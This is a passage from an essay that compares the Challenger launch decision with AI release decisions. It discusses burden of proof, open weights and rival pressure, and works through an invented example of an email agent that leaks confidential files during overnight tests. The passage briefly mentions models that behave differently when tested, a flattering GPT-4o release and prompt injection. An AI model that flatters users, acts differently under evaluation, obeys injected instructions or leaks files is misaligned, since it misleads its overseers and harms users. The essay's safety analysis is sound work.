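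The claim about oversight has the best support, since OpenAI and Anthropic both judge their own models under policies they wrote themselves. The claim about production pressure is weaker. Barkett and colleagues say that this pressure has put the burden of proof on people who urge caution in AI, as it did at NASA. They treat the reversed burden of proof at NASA as settled, although Thiokol's Brian Russell and Marshall's George Hardy both remembered an ordinary review. Three of the four works they cite on AI date from 2018 or earlier, so those three can't describe recent release decisions. Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4 is a counterexample, because it required stronger safeguards when a test was inconclusive.

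Barkett and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They chose accidents with thorough records, which show how the mechanisms work but not how often organisations with the same mechanisms avoid disaster. The theory is based on hardware that engineers could inspect and measure. AI developers are also much more aware of these risks than NASA was. Resignations and revised safety policies could be signs that a company is getting used to danger or that it is learning.

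They propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing danger. Researchers would collect successive versions of each company's safety policies, record whether each change made the rules stricter or looser, and compare the changes with safety findings and competitors' moves. A company that is learning would revise its rules in response to new safety evidence, while one that is normalizing danger would loosen them over time, with changes that follow competitors' moves.

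The direction of the changes matters more than their timing. Bad news about safety led Marshall and Thiokol to loosen their standard for O-ring damage after 41-B and again after 51-B. Someone who looked only at the dates would mistake this for learning, because both changes followed new safety evidence. Researchers who try this test on AI companies should therefore look hardest at rules that loosen after a failed test or an incident, whatever competitors were doing at the time.

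### Who has to prove what

In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both, who has to prove what depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss warnings of human extinction from AI need a far stronger case than people who raise them.

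Price sees three differences between Challenger and AI. Thiokol's engineers were clearly the experts on the part they were worried about, whereas leading AI scientists disagree about systems that don't exist yet. NASA had institutions responsible for weighing the engineers' advice, while similar institutions for AI were still being created in 2023. And Challenger carried seven people, while AI might put eight billion at risk. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, Price suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

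A low bar for taking a warning seriously means that somebody has to investigate it, but the release may still be justified after they have. Price considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster, and replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI as a whole, but a weaker one for a single update, which may add very little to the total risk. The argument also assumes that releasing could be catastrophic but waiting could not. If waiting could also lead to catastrophe, it is much less clear which side has the burden of proof.

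Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the focus on extinction from future AI because it draws attention away from the harm that existing systems do. (AUC is a common score for how well a model classifies things.) Their view on the burden of proof is still close to Price's. They favour assurance cases, in which an organisation states what its system can safely do and supports each claim with evidence.

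They also argue that letting people object is not enough, and that an organisation must agree beforehand to treat a particular concern as decisive. This fits the night of 27 January better than the popular story that the engineers were silenced. Boisjoly spoke freely and at length, but nothing he could say about the cold was certain to stop the launch.

### How an AI release differs from a shuttle launch

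NASA couldn't call Challenger back after its boosters lit, whereas OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. The ability to withdraw a model is a reason to accept weaker evidence, provided the company notices the problem quickly and withdrawing the model stops the harm. Withdrawal doesn't recover stolen data, for example. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't withdraw the model because anyone may keep a copy, whereas NASA could ground its three remaining shuttles. Publishing weights therefore calls for more evidence than offering the same model through the company's own servers.

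Delaying an AI release may also have worse consequences than delaying the Challenger launch would have had. No rival stood to overtake NASA if Challenger launched a day later, but an AI company that waits may let a less careful competitor take the lead. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, calls the largest firms "hostages of one another", because one company's recklessness can push the others to follow.

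Competition from less careful rivals is a real argument for releasing, but its weight depends on the length of the delay. Suppose that waiting two weeks adds 1 percentage point to the chance that a less careful rival takes the lead, and that the rival's lead would add 5 points to the chance of a catastrophe. The delay then adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, to the chance of catastrophe. Waiting is still safer if it removes more risk than that. A long halt by one company would add more risk, and a delay that its rivals matched would add much less. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, notes that Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down. If they act on it, the argument from rivalry will be much weaker.

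AI failures are also harder to define and measure. Engineers could measure erosion in thousandths of an inch, but there is no comparable unit for flattery or deception. A model may also behave differently because it is being tested, which rubber does not. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug software for testing that same model, a risk Anthropic itself disclosed. These problems are reasons to trust good test results less. They also weaken the comparison with NASA, because it is hard to show that a company has grown used to breaking a standard if it never had a clear one.

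AI developers can usually test much faster than Thiokol could. Thiokol would have needed new equipment to test a cold joint realistically. A developer can often put a model through hundreds of new situations in a day. An AI company therefore has less excuse than Thiokol for reaching its deadline without a crucial measurement.

Finally, AI developers discuss the dangers of their products in public, while Moore and Aldrich didn't know that Thiokol had objected. Top managers at AI developers are therefore more likely to know about the general risks, though they may still miss a warning about a particular release. Knowing about a risk also doesn't guarantee action. NASA headquarters learned in August 1985 that the field joint lacked a dependable backup, and shuttles kept flying. Prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take control of a model that reads them, is also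 a well-known weakness. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) asks whether anyone will care about it before it causes economic harm big enough to make headlines.

### What would have changed the decision that night

Many lessons from Challenger sound sensible, but some of them would not have stopped the launch.

Before they see the results, companies should decide who has to prove what. When Thiokol advised against launching, Marshall's managers challenged the advice at length. But in Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, NASA accepted Thiokol's later advice to launch "without any probing discussion". Challenger very probably would not have launched if NASA had already agreed not to fly with the joint colder than in any test or flight unless the contractor could show that it would seal. Thiokol could not have shown this, because Kilminster wrote in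 his fax that the temperature data were inconclusive.

Waivers are the weak point of such a rule. Mulloy had waived his own launch constraint for six flights in a row, so someone outside the booster project would have needed to control the waivers. Kroll and colleagues describe a working example from large internet companies, called an error budget. Managers agree in advance on a limit for how much a service may fail, and new features are delayed if it exceeds that limit. Leaders can usually override the limit, but they have to account for doing so afterwards.

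*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* similarly recommends fixed criteria for each stage of AI testing, and praises Apollo for never moving a milestone to suit the schedule. This overstates Apollo's record, because NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon earlier than originally planned, partly because the lunar module was late. Plans will sometimes change for good reasons, so a rule needs a procedure for exceptions as well as a threshold.

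Companies should also treat an untested condition as missing evidence, not as a pass or a fail. Thiokol had never established a safe temperature range for the joint, although Kroll and colleagues describe Challenger as a loss of understanding of that range. Lund's 53°F limit already applied this principle, but it was dropped that night, partly because Mulloy could point to the two gas tests at 30°F. An agreed definition of a test would have helped. For example, if a test had counted only when the joint opened as it does in flight, the gas tests would have been excluded, the coldest relevant result would have been a ground firing at 47°F, and the launch would probably have been delayed. A ban on all untested conditions would be too strict, though, since it would have ruled out Artemis II's new return path. When evidence is missing, companies should consider running the test, restricting the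 use or adding a safeguard before they consider cancelling.

Thiokol's charts left out the flights without O-ring damage. Counting them would probably not have changed the launch decision by itself, because Marshall's managers thought the joint could tolerate the damage. The count would have been more useful months earlier, as an argument for doing the cold tests sooner. An AI developer with good logs can count its runs without failures in minutes.

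The person who makes the final decision should see the original recommendation and any remaining dissent. Moore saw neither. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought that fuller information would very probably have stopped the launch, but its formal finding was only that, if the readiness reviews had clearly reported the doubts about the joint, "it seems likely" that the launch "might not have occurred when it did". According to Rogers's summary, Hardy testified that he would not have recommended launching if he had known how widely Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

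If the dissent had been passed on, Moore would have had Lund's chart and Kilminster's fax side by side, with no new measurement to explain the change in recommendation. That would probably have been enough for a delay, though Aldrich couldn't say what he would have decided. Appointing a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for passing on real dissent. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which devil's advocates had little effect when their disagreement wasn't genuine.

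The last lesson is to separate the technical finding from the schedule decision. McDonald had asked for this on the afternoon of the 27th, but Mason then asked Lund to put on his management hat. If Lund had been limited to signing a statement of what his engineers could show about the joint at 29°F, and Kilminster had decided separately whether to launch, the launch would probably not have gone ahead. Lund didn't know how far below 53°F Thiokol could go, so he could hardly have written that the joint was safe, and Kilminster had already refused once to go against his engineers. However, Mulloy's technical arguments might have changed Lund's mind anyway.

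### An invented release

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent in two days. The agent answers customers' email, and the main safety concern is that it might send a confidential file to the wrong person. It has passed all 400 tests of its usual mode, in which an employee is present. The company then runs 30 tests of a new feature that lets the agent work unattended overnight, and the agent leaks a file in two of them.

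Someone in a hurry might report that the agent passed 428 of 430 tests, or 99.5%. That is accurate but hides the pattern. If the setting made no difference, the chance that both failures would fall among the 30 overnight tests would be (30 × 29) ÷ (430 × 429), or about 1 in 212. Overnight work is therefore probably riskier, but the tests leave a lot of doubt about how much:

| | Familiar use | Overnight use |
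|---|---|---|
| Failures | 0 of 400 | 2 of 30 |
| Observed failure rate | 0% | 6.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0% to 0.9% | 0.8% to 22% |
| Expected tasks per day (assumed) | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Leaks per day implied by the interval | 0 to 870 | 41 to 1,100 |

Even after 400 clean tests, the agent could still cause hundreds of leaks a day, because it will do so many tasks. For familiar use, the company would need further evidence, such as the record of an earlier version that has done the same work for months. The rates in the table also apply only if the tests resemble real work. If the testers deliberately chose difficult cases, the true rates could be much lower.

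The company should begin by reading the logs of the two failures, which may take only an hour. The failures may have a single cause, or one of the tests may have been faulty. Two days may also be enough to run another 170 overnight tests, making 200 in all. If none of the new tests fails, the interval becomes 0.1% to 3.6%. If 11 fail, about the same rate as before, it becomes 3.5% to 11%.

If engineers change the agent to fix the problem, the two old failures no longer measure its failure rate, and the new version has no test record yet. It would have to pass 299 overnight tests in a row before the company could be 95% confident that it leaks less than 1% of the time.

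Meanwhile, the company can do several things short of cancelling the release:

- Release the agent on time with overnight work switched off.
- Allow overnight work, but hold every attachment until a person has approved it.
- Offer overnight work to a few customers who know about the leaks and will use it only with harmless files.
- Postpone the whole release for a week and look for the cause.

Switching off overnight work looks best if the evidence for familiar use is good. If each leak costs $1,000 and the overnight feature would earn $20,000 a day, even the 41 leaks a day at the bottom of the interval would cost $41,000, about twice what the feature would earn. The company doesn't need to know the exact failure rate to see that it should delay the feature. At that rate, the feature would be profitable only if each leak cost less than about $490.

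Human approval could make overnight work acceptable, but the company would have to test the approval step too. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reports that David Robinson wants "layers of redundancy" in AI releases. Challenger had two O-rings in each joint, but joint rotation could disable both. Similarly, the mistake that caused the leak could also mislead an employee who reads only the agent's description of an attachment. An employee who opens the file is much more likely to catch the mistake.

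A trial with a few customers should expand only when new results show that overnight work is safe enough. Barkett and colleagues point out that if each stage of a release goes ahead unless somebody proves a failure, the burden of proof again falls on those who object, as it did at NASA. The company should write down the required result before the trial starts, and give someone who isn't responsible for the release date the power to stop the trial.

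The choice is harder if the company plans to publish the agent's weights. Users could then switch overnight work back on or remove the approval step, and the company couldn't withdraw copies they had downloaded. The company could still offer the agent on its own servers in two days and withhold the weights until it understands the two leaks.
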